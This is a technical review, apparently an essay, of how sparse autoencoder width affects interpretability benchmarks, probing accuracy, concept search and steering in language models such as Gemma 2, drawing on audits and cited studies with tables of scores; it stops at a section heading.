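Karvonen and colleagues think SCR falls with width because of feature splitting. If a wide SAE splits information about gender among more latents, switching off 20 of them removes less of it. They also consider a simpler explanation, that 20 latents are 0.5% of a 4K dictionary but 0.03% of a 65K one.

These explanations overlap, because the share of the dictionary switched off matters only if a concept has more latents in a larger dictionary, which is what splitting means. If gender had exactly one latent at both widths, switching it off would work equally well in both SAEs, even though it would be a smaller share of the wide one. Testing whether switching off more latents in the wide SAE makes up for the loss would be more useful than choosing between the explanations.

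To find out, Karvonen and colleagues compared SCR at 16K and 65K with between 5 and 500 latents switched off. They report that SAEs other than Matryoshka still did worse at 65K, and conclude that the number of latents switched off doesn't fully explain the drop. But the caption of their plot lists both ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs as improving with width. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on splitting or absorption, because ReLU SAEs aren't designed to prevent either and had the worst absorption of the seven designs.

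In their earlier post, however, they call the advantage of small SAEs at a fixed number of latents "perhaps unsurprising", because that number is a larger fraction of a small SAE's latents. When they compared each TopK SAE's best result across 10, 50, 100 and 500 latents, they saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs.

Chanin's measurements of the two Gemma Scope SAEs make a more direct comparison possible.

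| Latents switched off | SCR, 16K | SCR, 65K | TPP, 16K | TPP, 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

When the same number of latents is switched off in each SAE, the 16K SAE scores clearly higher on SCR with up to 50 latents, but not with 100 or more. The result reverses when the same share of each dictionary is switched off. Five latents out of 16K are the same share as 20 out of 65K, and at that share the 65K SAE has higher SCR (0.263 against 0.215) and TPP (0.045 against 0.022). In the other rows, the only available comparison switches off five times as many latents in the 65K SAE instead of four, which slightly favours it. In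 each of these comparisons, it matches or beats the 16K SAE on both scores.

The wide SAE also comes close to the narrow one on SCR without an equal share of its latents being switched off. Two to two and a half times as many latents are enough. Switching off 20 latents in the wide SAE gives 0.263, compared with 0.287 for 10 in the narrow one, and switching off 50 gives 0.349, compared with 0.363 for 20. The wide SAE's best SCR with any number of latents is still lower, at 0.364 compared with 0.410. But most of the gap in this pair seems to come from concepts being split across more latents, not from different concepts being harder to tell apart.

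The extra pieces still add work if a person has to inspect every latent before switching it off. Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 latents for their main results because a person could reasonably check that many by hand.

### An audit of the scores

Whether these numbers mean much depends on how good the scores are. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. The audit leaves out absorption because that test measures one specific fault rather than general quality.

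#### Noise from rerunning the benchmark

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same 65K Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The SAE did not change, so any difference between runs was noise from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and the $t$ value of 2.78 allows for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from only five runs.

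| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SAEBench's original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents off | 0.345 | 0.039 |

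The thresholds are rough because the noise differed by up to about a factor of two between the four SAEs that Chanin tested this way. RAVEL's low threshold applies only to the combined score. The two scores that make it up are much noisier, but their errors nearly cancel, probably because a selection of latents that changes the target fact more often also disturbs other facts more often.

With 10 latents off, SCR drops by 0.113 between the two Gemma Scope SAEs. That is over three times the threshold, so noise in the test doesn't explain it. The small gains in RAVEL and automated interpretability also exceed their thresholds. With 50 latents off, the TPP gap of 0.044 would be too small to trust if each score came from a single run. When each score is the mean of five runs, the formula gives a threshold a little over a third as large, and the gap exceeds it. The TPP gaps with 10 and 20 latents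 off don't exceed this lower threshold.

#### Changes during training

A good score should normally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points during training. With 10 latents switched off, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 50 or more latents off, both SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs. Someone relying on these scores alone would stop training early.

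This matters for comparing widths in Gemma Scope, where the 65K SAE was trained on 4 billion more tokens than the 16K one. If SCR kept falling at even the slower of the two rates, the extra training alone would lower it by 0.13, more than the gap between the two SAEs. The decline probably levels off long before that, and JumpReLU SAEs may behave differently from BatchTopK ones. Still, longer training could explain part or even most of the SCR gap in Gemma Scope.

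It's hard to say whether undertraining made the SCR of SAEBench's own wide SAEs look too high or too low. Karvonen and colleagues saw most scores rise quickly over the first 50 million tokens and then slowly up to 500 million, while Chanin measured the decline from 100 million tokens onwards.

Chanin also trained four closely related Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each. For SCR with 10 latents switched off, a different variant scored highest with each seed, and differences between the variants explained only 9% of the variation in scores. Scores may differ more between widths than between these variants, but a comparison with one SAE per width can't rule out chance.

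#### SAEs with known answers

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, using five designs and seven L0 values. Chanin then ranked the SAEs by how closely their decoder directions matched the true directions, and compared this ranking with the one from each score. The correlation between two rankings is +1 if they agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

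For SCR, the correlation was +0.65 with 10 latents switched off, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents off, a perfect SAE that Chanin constructed from the true concepts scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three altered versions of the artificial data, the correlation with 10 latents off ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, but each of these tests used only five trained SAEs.

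TPP's correlation with quality was −0.03 with 10 latents off and +0.60 with 500. However, the correlation was also high (+0.71) for rare concepts that the SAEs were too narrow to represent, where there should have been none, which casts doubt on the +0.60. For concepts that the SAEs could represent, sparse probing's correlations ranged from +0.48 to +0.87.

The results from switching off 500 latents may be less relevant to wide SAEs, because 500 latents are 12% of a dictionary of 4,096 but less than 1% of one with 65,536. SCR and TPP scores do fall when an SAE has a severe fault. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16K Gemma Scope SAE, both scores dropped to about zero and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores did not change, because they depend only on when latents fire.

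Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs, and rates the 113-dataset version of sparse probing as the most reliable of the tests. None of Chanin's own training runs compared different widths, so the audit does not directly show that SCR or TPP ranks widths wrongly, but it removes the reason to trust rankings based on them.

### Whether width still appears to harm separation

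Setting aside SCR and TPP, most of the evidence that width harms separation comes from absorption, which rose with width in the original first-letter experiments, in SAEBench's own SAEs and in Gemma Scope up to a million latents. A correction by Karvonen and colleagues adds some indirect support. They first found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in other designs, but after they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They attribute the earlier result to a large number of dead latents. An SAE with many dead latents is effectively narrower, so this fits the idea that more working latents lead to more absorption.

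However, all of these results use the same first-letter task, and nobody has audited the absorption score for noise in the same way. They also cover only one way of failing to separate concepts. The RAVEL score, which directly measures whether one fact can be changed without changing the others, was 0.01 higher in the wider of the two Gemma Scope SAEs. That difference is too small to show that width helps, given that the two SAEs had different amounts of training, but it gives no sign that width hurts.

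The evidence from SCR supports a narrower claim than the one Karvonen and colleagues made. In an ordinary SAE, switching off only 10 or 20 latents probably removes less of a concept from a wide dictionary than from a narrow one. The difference largely disappears when more latents are switched off, at least in the one pair with detailed figures.

Matryoshka SAEs may avoid even this drawback. Chopra saw fewer unrelated concepts at a late layer in the wider SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, which are Matryoshka SAEs. The forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the suite's 262K SAEs with an L0 of 30 to 60 to most users for finding latents connected to a behaviour, including for steering.

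## Probing accuracy at different widths

A wider SAE can lower a classifier's score by splitting a concept across several latents, even if together they cover the concept just as well. Suppose a latent in a narrow SAE fires on 90% of the texts that have some concept and on none of the others. A classifier that uses only this latent has a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, of (0.90 + 1.00)/2 = 0.95. In a wider SAE, four latents divide the same texts without overlap. They catch 30%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the positive cases, still with no false positives.

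| Latents used by the probe ($k$) | Cases caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.775 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.95 |

With one latent, the wider SAE scores 0.30 lower than the narrower one, and with four latents the two score the same. If splitting were the main effect of width, wide SAEs should do worse at $k = 1$ and catch up as $k$ grows. The size of the drop depends on how the concept's cases are divided among the latents. If one latent covered 75% of the cases and three others covered 5% each, the score at $k = 1$ would be 0.875. If the concept were split equally among 40 latents, even five of them would cover only 11% of the cases, for a score of 0.56.

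Greater width can also raise the score. Suppose the narrow SAE has no latent for the concept, and its best substitute is a latent for something broader, which fires on 90% of the texts with the concept and 40% of the texts without it. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. A wider SAE with a dedicated latent could reach 0.95. An average over many concepts combines such gains with losses from splitting, so it can stay flat even if width affects the accuracy for individual concepts.

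### Choosing the best of more latents

An early test favoured wide SAEs. In the probing test by Gao and colleagues, an SAE's score on each of the 61 datasets is the loss of its best single-latent classifier:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label (0 or 1), $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted value into a probability. A lower loss is better. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, the loss generally fell as width grew. Raising the number of active latents lowered the loss up to a point and then raised it. Single latents did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream.

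This test is more favorable to wide SAEs than the example above. The value $z_i$ is the latent's value before the TopK step sets most latents to zero, so the classifier can still use a latent that narrowly misses the top $k$. The formula also takes the minimum over all latents, so a wider SAE has more candidates, and it uses the same average to choose the latent and to score it. Some of the improvement with width could therefore be due to chance on a finite dataset.

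Picking the best latent from a wider autoencoder gives more chances for a useless latent to score well by luck. A common measure of a classifier is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. On 1,024 examples, half of them positive, the AUC of a useless latent varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.018. By a rough calculation, the best of 16,384 independent useless latents would reach about 0.57, and the best of a million about 0.59. Going from 16K to a million latents therefore adds less than 0.02 by luck, and testing the chosen latent on new examples removes this gain.

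The problem is much worse with little data. A latent unrelated to the concept has about a one in 92,000 chance of perfectly separating ten positive examples from ten negative ones. A dictionary of 16,384 such latents has about a one in six chance of containing at least one that does, and a dictionary of a million would contain about eleven.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with versions in which some core components keep their random starting values throughout training. When the probe uses a single latent, the partly random versions classify concepts about as accurately as the fully trained ones at every level of sparsity. The paper attributes this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will line up with a concept by chance. Such a latent may also predict the label on new texts, so its accuracy there is not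 evidence that training found the concept. If this effect grew strongly with width, probing scores would rise steadily with width, but in the larger studies they mostly do not.

### The study on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Many are harder than recognising a language or a topic.

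For each task, the researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and encoded the activation at layer 20 with a Gemma Scope SAE. They used only the last token of each text, whereas SAEBench averages each latent over all tokens. A latent that fires on a name in the middle of the text therefore helps only if it also fires on the last token. Otherwise, they ranked the latents and trained the classifier much as SAEBench does, with up to 1,024 training examples per task. They measured AUC on separate test sets, which averaged 1,945 examples.

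Because the ranking uses only training texts, a wide SAE cannot gain from chance matches to the test set. However, the researchers used test scores to choose the SAEs and values of $k$ for their later experiments. They call this a slight leak, and it's unlikely to matter much because they relied on trends across all the datasets.

Across all the Gemma Scope SAEs at this layer, with widths from 16K to one million, narrower SAEs gave more accurate probes, but the slope was almost zero. These results are averaged over datasets, L0 and the number of latents in the probe ($k$). L0 and $k$ had larger effects than width, and increasing either one improved the probes.

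Even the small decline may come from differences in sparsity rather than width. Gemma Scope's wide SAEs tend to have lower L0, so an average over the available SAEs does not compare widths at equal L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the standard SAEs have a mean L0 of 153 at width 16K and 82 at width one million. If layer 20 of the 9B model has a similar imbalance, wide SAEs would score lower on average even if width had no effect. Averaging over $k$ also hides the pattern that splitting should produce, a loss at $k = 1$ that shrinks as $k$ grows.

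### Comparison with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether SAE probes improve on ordinary ones. Their baselines were logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three widths (16K, 131K and 1M), each at its highest L0. The selected width could therefore differ between datasets.

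This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. That condition fails when labels are noisy or texts are shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | nothing | slightly lower average when added to the baselines |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
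| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped at random | no average gain over logistic regression (16K SAE, 128 latents) |
| Distribution shift | altered test texts in 8 datasets | often worse than logistic regression (131K SAE) |

With ample data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score still fell slightly. With very few examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probes, starting with the narrowest SAE, and still found no gain. On Llama 3.1 8B, where they used a single SAE with 128K latents, SAE probes also did not improve on the baselines in the first four conditions.

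A probe can fail when the texts change. In the 131K SAE, for example, a latent for "living room" has an AUC of 0.99 at separating English test texts that contain the phrase from those that don't. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase. The experiment used only one width, so we don't know whether a narrower SAE would have a more general latent that works in both languages or no suitable latent.

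Latents unrelated to the concept can also score highly. Another latent in the same SAE has an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks about the topic of a news story. Its automatic description is about mathematical and programming notation, and the researchers conclude that it separates the classes by text length. A test set with the same difference in length would not reveal the mistake, and a larger dictionary has more latents that could match a class in this way.

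A latent from the widest SAE did have an advantage in one case. It fires on ungrammatical sentences and has an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of its apparent errors turned out to be errors in the labels. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences went against 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the corrected labels most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression. On the full set of corrected labels, all three were about equally accurate. Logistic regression could also expose the bad labels, and the researchers did not look for a similar latent in a narrower SAE.

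Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological weapons. Those probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 of their datasets with 128 latents. The share of datasets where SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from all tokens. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using the whole text rather than from the SAE.

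### Seven widths at similar sparsity

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the same 113 tasks on Gemma 2 2B and published accuracies for individual Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. They tested seven widths, each at several values of L0, so widths can be compared at equal sparsity, which an overall average does not allow. The table shows accuracy with one and with five latents. The last three columns use the SAE with the highest L0 tested at each width.

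| Width | L0 ≈ 20, $k$ = 1 | L0 ≈ 20, $k$ = 5 | L0 ≈ 70, $k$ = 1 | L0 ≈ 70, $k$ = 5 | Highest L0 | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.805 | 445 | 0.773 | 0.817 |
| 32K | 0.738 | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.799 | 360 | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| 65K | 0.736 | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.799 | 297 | 0.779 | 0.818 |
| 131K | 0.728 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.791 | 264 | 0.781 | 0.814 |
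| 262K | 0.724 | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.791 | 243 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
| 524K | 0.713 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.788 | 227 | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| 1M | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.789 | 207 | 0.779 | 0.810 |

At an L0 of about 20, probing accuracy clearly falls as the autoencoder gets wider. From a width of 16K to one million latents, it drops by 0.031 when the probe uses one latent and by 0.037 when it uses five. Nearly all of this loss occurs beyond 65K. At an L0 of about 70, the losses are 0.010 and 0.016. At the highest L0 values, the accuracy of one-latent probes shows no consistent trend with width.

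These numbers would fit a concept splitting into dozens of latents, as in the example with 40. They do not fit a split into only a few, because five latents should then close most of the gap, and they close none of it. It may also be that in a wide SAE with a low L0, most of the few latents active on the last token are very specific, and none represents a general concept. Feature absorption would have this effect. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

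With a high L0 and one latent, the widest SAE looks slightly better than the narrowest. It scores 0.779 at an L0 of 207, while the 16K SAE scores 0.768 at an L0 of 176 and 0.773 at 445. With five latents, the 16K SAE at an L0 of 176 leads by 0.003. Splitting predicts the opposite pattern. The result could arise if, at high L0, the wide SAE more often had a single good latent for a concept that the narrow SAE represented with several. The one-latent difference of about 0.01 is well above the 0.004 that rerunning this benchmark can produce by chance, but there is only one SAE at each setting.

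L0 has a larger effect than width throughout the table. In the million-latent SAEs, increasing L0 from 19 to 207 raises accuracy with one latent from 0.703 to 0.779. No change in width at a fixed L0 in the table changes accuracy as much. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also runs the 113 tasks on dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as wide as the activation, but it raises L0 along with width, from about 32 to 64 and 128, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of width alone.

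*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested a different SAE design, with 16K and 32K latents, on Gemma 2 2B at L0 values from 40 to 320. Here too, the highest L0 gave the best accuracy on the 113 tasks at both widths and in both layers, though not always on SAEBench's simpler tasks. The design clearly outperformed existing SAEs on SAEBench but only marginally on the 113 tasks, so a result on one set of tasks may not hold on the other.

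### Equal training data and several seeds

The Gemma Scope SAEs differ in training data as well as width, and the results above include only one SAE per setting. Vafaii and colleagues also trained their own SAEs at four widths, with five random seeds for each ordinary design and width. They trained every SAE on layer 12 activations from Gemma 2 2B for the same 50 million tokens, after rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in all directions. The table gives mean accuracy with one latent, then with five.

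| Width | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.767 / 0.814 | 0.768 / 0.810 | 0.771 / 0.812 |
| 65K | 0.770 / 0.814 | 0.772 / 0.811 | 0.776 / 0.812 |
| 131K | 0.773 / 0.814 | 0.773 / 0.814 | 0.785 / 0.816 |
| 524K | 0.773 / 0.814 | 0.774 / 0.813 | 0.789 / 0.817 |

For the two ordinary designs, a dictionary 32 times as wide improves accuracy with one latent by 0.006. Scores of single seeds typically vary by 0.001 to 0.004, so with five seeds per width the gain is probably real. With five latents, BatchTopK does not improve and Matryoshka gains 0.003. Each design uses the L0 that gave the best accuracy at each width. For BatchTopK, this L0 rises from 400 to 800, which may account for some of the gain. For Matryoshka SAEs, it is 200 at three of the widths (16K, 131K and 524K), and the gain between them is just as large. These SAEs therefore come closest to isolating the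 effect of width, and they show a slight improvement.

Width might help more with more training data, since 50 million tokens is very little for half a million latents. But the Gemma Scope SAE of the same width and an L0 of 227, which was trained on 8 billion tokens, also scores 0.774 with one latent. This is not a controlled test of training length, because the two SAEs also differ in design, L0 and activation scaling, but it gives no sign that more data would make wide SAEs much better probes.

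The researchers created the third design, BeFOND, themselves and trained it with three seeds. It has no encoder and instead starts with a guess for the latents, which it revises over about ten steps. During these steps, latents that explain the same part of the activation suppress one another. An ordinary encoder computes each latent from a single fixed reading of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues prove for a simple model of the data that when decoder directions overlap, no such reading can give the exact probability that a feature is present. Wider dictionaries pack more directions into the same space, which could make this limitation worse.

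BeFOND's accuracy with one latent rises by 0.018 across the four widths, three times the gain of the others. Accuracy in ordinary SAEs may therefore stay flat partly because of how they choose their active latents, rather than because there are few useful concepts to add. BeFOND's advantage depends on the measure. By AUC, it starts behind BatchTopK at 16K (0.781 against 0.798) and is only level with it at 524K (0.805 against 0.803). A fourth method, which also revises its latents in steps but learns its dictionary differently, fell from 0.761 to 0.751 as width increased, so revising the latents is evidently not enough to make wider SAEs better for probing.

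### Searching for concepts without labelled examples

All these tests use a known concept and labelled examples of it. That suits ordinary classifiers, which can learn a direction for the concept directly from the full activation. An SAE is more useful when there are no labelled examples, or when a researcher does not yet know what to look for.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used SAEs for such tasks. They ran each document through a language model and recorded each latent's highest value across all tokens. This turns a document into a list of numbers, one per latent, and each latent has a short description of what it responds to. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents and takes its input from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The documents can come from any source, because the model only processes the text and doesn't need to have generated it.

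To search for documents with a property, such as a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Compare the query with the descriptions of all the latents, and keep the most similar ones.
2. Optionally, ask a language model to discard irrelevant latents and rank the rest.
3. Score each document by a weighted sum of the chosen latents' values, and return the documents with the highest scores.

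Jiang and colleagues tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 queries per collection. They compared it with keyword search and with ordinary text embeddings, which represent a document as a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. The SAE generally matched or beat these methods. It did best on chat responses, reasoning traces and general web text, and they note that the SAE was trained on chats. For the query about repetitive loops, an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating the same French phrase.

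The same list of numbers can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. In one test, the researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others explained the rules of baseball in slang. The researchers recovered these combinations by looking for pairs of latents that had unrelated descriptions but fired on the same documents. A language model that read all the texts found them only some of the time. The method also linked mathematical prompts to responses containing "I hope it is correct" in the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Further tests showed that Tulu 3 had learned to produce this phrase and sometimes included it in answers about programming.

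Width should help more in an open search than in the 113 tasks. A classifier for a known concept can combine latents only loosely related to it, because the labels determine their weights. An open search depends on latents whose descriptions match the query, and wider SAEs have latents for rarer concepts. Splitting a concept across several latents should also do less harm, because the search can add up all the latents whose descriptions fit. Jiang and colleagues found that combining latents was necessary, and that relying almost entirely on the best match gave poor results.

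However, they did not establish that wider SAEs are better for search. Their main experiments use one width, and they list SAEs of different sizes as a possible improvement. A wider SAE could also make some tasks harder. They point out that when documents are grouped by emotion, an SAE with many latents for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness from one another more than it separates sadness from surprise. Search also depends on the latents' descriptions. When the researchers rewrote these using chats and web text, retrieval improved on similar texts. A wider SAE would need accurate descriptions for many more latents.

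## Steering at different widths

Widening an SAE has had no consistent effect on steering in the few experiments that compare widths. Latents from a 16K SAE and a 65K SAE needed the same average steering strength to make Gemma 2 2B refuse more requests. In an astronomy model, the middle of three widths gave the weakest steering, and changing the random seed moved the result by up to 18 percentage points. How researchers choose latents seems to matter more than width, but most studies of that choice do not vary width.

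### How splitting can weaken a push

Suppose that $g$ is the direction for cities in general, and that a wide SAE has no latent along $g$. Instead, it has a latent for San Francisco with the decoder direction

$$v = \cos\theta\; g + \sin\theta\; s$$

where $s$ is the part specific to San Francisco and $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $g$. Both $g$ and $s$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation moves it by $\alpha\cos\theta$ along $g$ and by $\alpha\sin\theta$ along $s$. To move it by 1 along $g$, an experimenter needs a strength of $1/\cos\theta$, and the push along $s$ is then $\tan\theta$.

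| Angle between latent and concept | Strength needed | Push off target |
|---|---|---|
| 17° | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 1.73 |

At 45 degrees, steering pushes the model as much toward San Francisco in particular as toward cities in general. The "short" latent in the absorption example has this angle because its decoder direction contains equal parts of the word and its first letter. Narrow SAEs also have this problem. The 17-degree tilt in the top row comes from the hedging example, where a single latent had to cover two concepts.

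The extra strength is a minor problem in itself, because experimenters tune the strength anyway. The off-target push is harder to avoid, because it grows in proportion to the strength.

Splitting does less harm if the experimenter finds the other pieces. Suppose that $m$ latents for different cities all lie at 45 degrees to $g$, and that their specific parts $s_i$ are perpendicular to one another. Adding each of them with strength $\sqrt{2}/m$ gives

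$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i = g + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

With $m$ latents, the push along $g$ is still 1, but the off-target push shrinks to $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.5 for four latents and 0.32 for ten. Real latents may share an unwanted component, which averaging would not remove.

If someone wants the model to write about San Francisco, $s$ is part of the target, and a latent for cities in general would not include it. A wide SAE is then the better choice, and sometimes the only one. For example, only Anthropic's two wider SAEs had the earthquake latents.

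### Counting the latents that affect the output

Sarkar and Deka's comparison of seven Gemma Scope widths showed how strongly L0 can distort a result. Sarkar and Deka also used the SAEs with matched L0 to find out how many of the added latents affect the model's output. They give latent $i$ the score

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\, z_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\right|\,\right]$$

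where $z_i$ is the latent's value, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities shift, and the average runs over 200 texts. The product is a first-order estimate of the latent's contribution to the shift. A latent counts as having an effect if its score exceeds the fixed threshold.

When the width grows 64-fold, from 16K to a million latents, the number of latents that fire with a frequency above 0.0001 grows 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number above the effect threshold grows only 4.35-fold, so their share of the latents that fire this often falls from 2.1% to 0.6%.

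#### The fixed threshold

These figures suggest that a wide dictionary mostly adds latents that do very little, but splitting can change how many latents pass the threshold without changing their combined effect. If a wider SAE splits a latent that scores 1.5 times the threshold into two that each score 0.75 times the threshold, the count falls from one to zero. The count can also rise, since a latent at ten times the threshold could become five latents at twice the threshold.

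Added latents might also score low because scores are averaged over texts. Wider SAEs add latents for rarer concepts, and a latent with a large effect on one text in 200 and none on the others scores only a two-hundredth of that effect. However, Sarkar and Deka found that rarely firing latents were more likely to pass the threshold in three of the four SAE designs they checked. They did not check JumpReLU, the design used in the width comparison.

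They also repeated the count with other thresholds.

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth in the count from 16K to 1M |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4 times |
| 0.3 | 12.3 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 4.4 times |

At the lowest threshold, the count grows faster than the number of firing latents, so the gap disappears. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to noise among the low scores. Before running the test, they had required growth below 10 times at four or more of the five thresholds. Growth was that low at only three, so they report the test as failed. Their appendix gives growth of 4.0 to 4.7 times for thresholds between a quarter of the original and four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with 12.3 times at 0.3.

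#### The dip and the ceiling

The count does not rise steadily with width.

| Width | 16K | 32K | 65K | 131K | 262K | 524K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents above the threshold | 328 | 240 | 171 | 532 | 488 | 763 | 1,427 |

Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip at 65K to latents splitting into pieces that each fall below the threshold. They had not saved the decoder directions needed to test this, so they compared the latents' scores instead and describe the result as only a proxy. The dip also makes the growth figure depend on the starting point. From 65K to a million latents, the count grows by a factor of 8.3 while the width grows by a factor of 16.

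The 95% confidence interval for the growth of 4.35 times is 3.86 to 4.91. It comes from resampling the latents of the same SAEs, so it leaves out any variation between training runs. The ceiling at which the count would eventually level off is much less certain. Sarkar and Deka estimate it at 1,990 latents by fitting a curve with two parameters to the four widest SAEs, with an interval of 0 to 4,225 by one method and 545 to 5,130 by another. The count has levelled off little so far. It grew 1.87 times when the width doubled from 524K to a million latents, although the million-latent SAE also had twice as much training data.

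Even a reliable count would be weak evidence about steering, because it measures what latents do at their natural values and steering pushes them far above those values. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the 16K SAE's decoder directions with random ones, the count fell only from 328 to 225. Most of the count therefore seems to come from something other than the decoder, which steering by adding a direction depends on entirely. The scores also had a correlation of only 0.36 with the effect of setting latents to zero.

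### The strength needed at 16K and 65K

A more direct test is to steer with latents from SAEs of two widths and compare the steering strength each requires. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Look Before You Steer*, using Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

From each SAE, they took the 300 latents whose firing rates rose most between neutral text and prompts on safety topics. They dropped those that barely changed the model's output when forced on, and kept 100. They then added each latent's decoder direction at eight strengths between 0.25 and 20. For each latent, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points.

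| | 16K | 65K |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that reached the goal | 88 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Mean strength needed | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Median strength needed | 3 | 3 |
| Mean similarity to the nearest decoder direction | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between crowding and strength needed | −0.29 | −0.44 |

For these latents, making the dictionary four times as wide did not change the steering strength. If splitting had moved most of them 45 degrees away from the general direction, the mean strength should have risen by about 40%. A change that large should be visible even though the strengths tested were so widely spaced, but a smaller one might be missed. The experiment covers only one behaviour, and its keyword test caught only 57.5% of refusals.

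Other comparisons of 16K and 65K SAEs are mixed. In the first-letter experiments, the 16K SAEs were better at changing which letter a model named, while RAVEL scores were almost the same at both widths.

#### Crowded decoder directions

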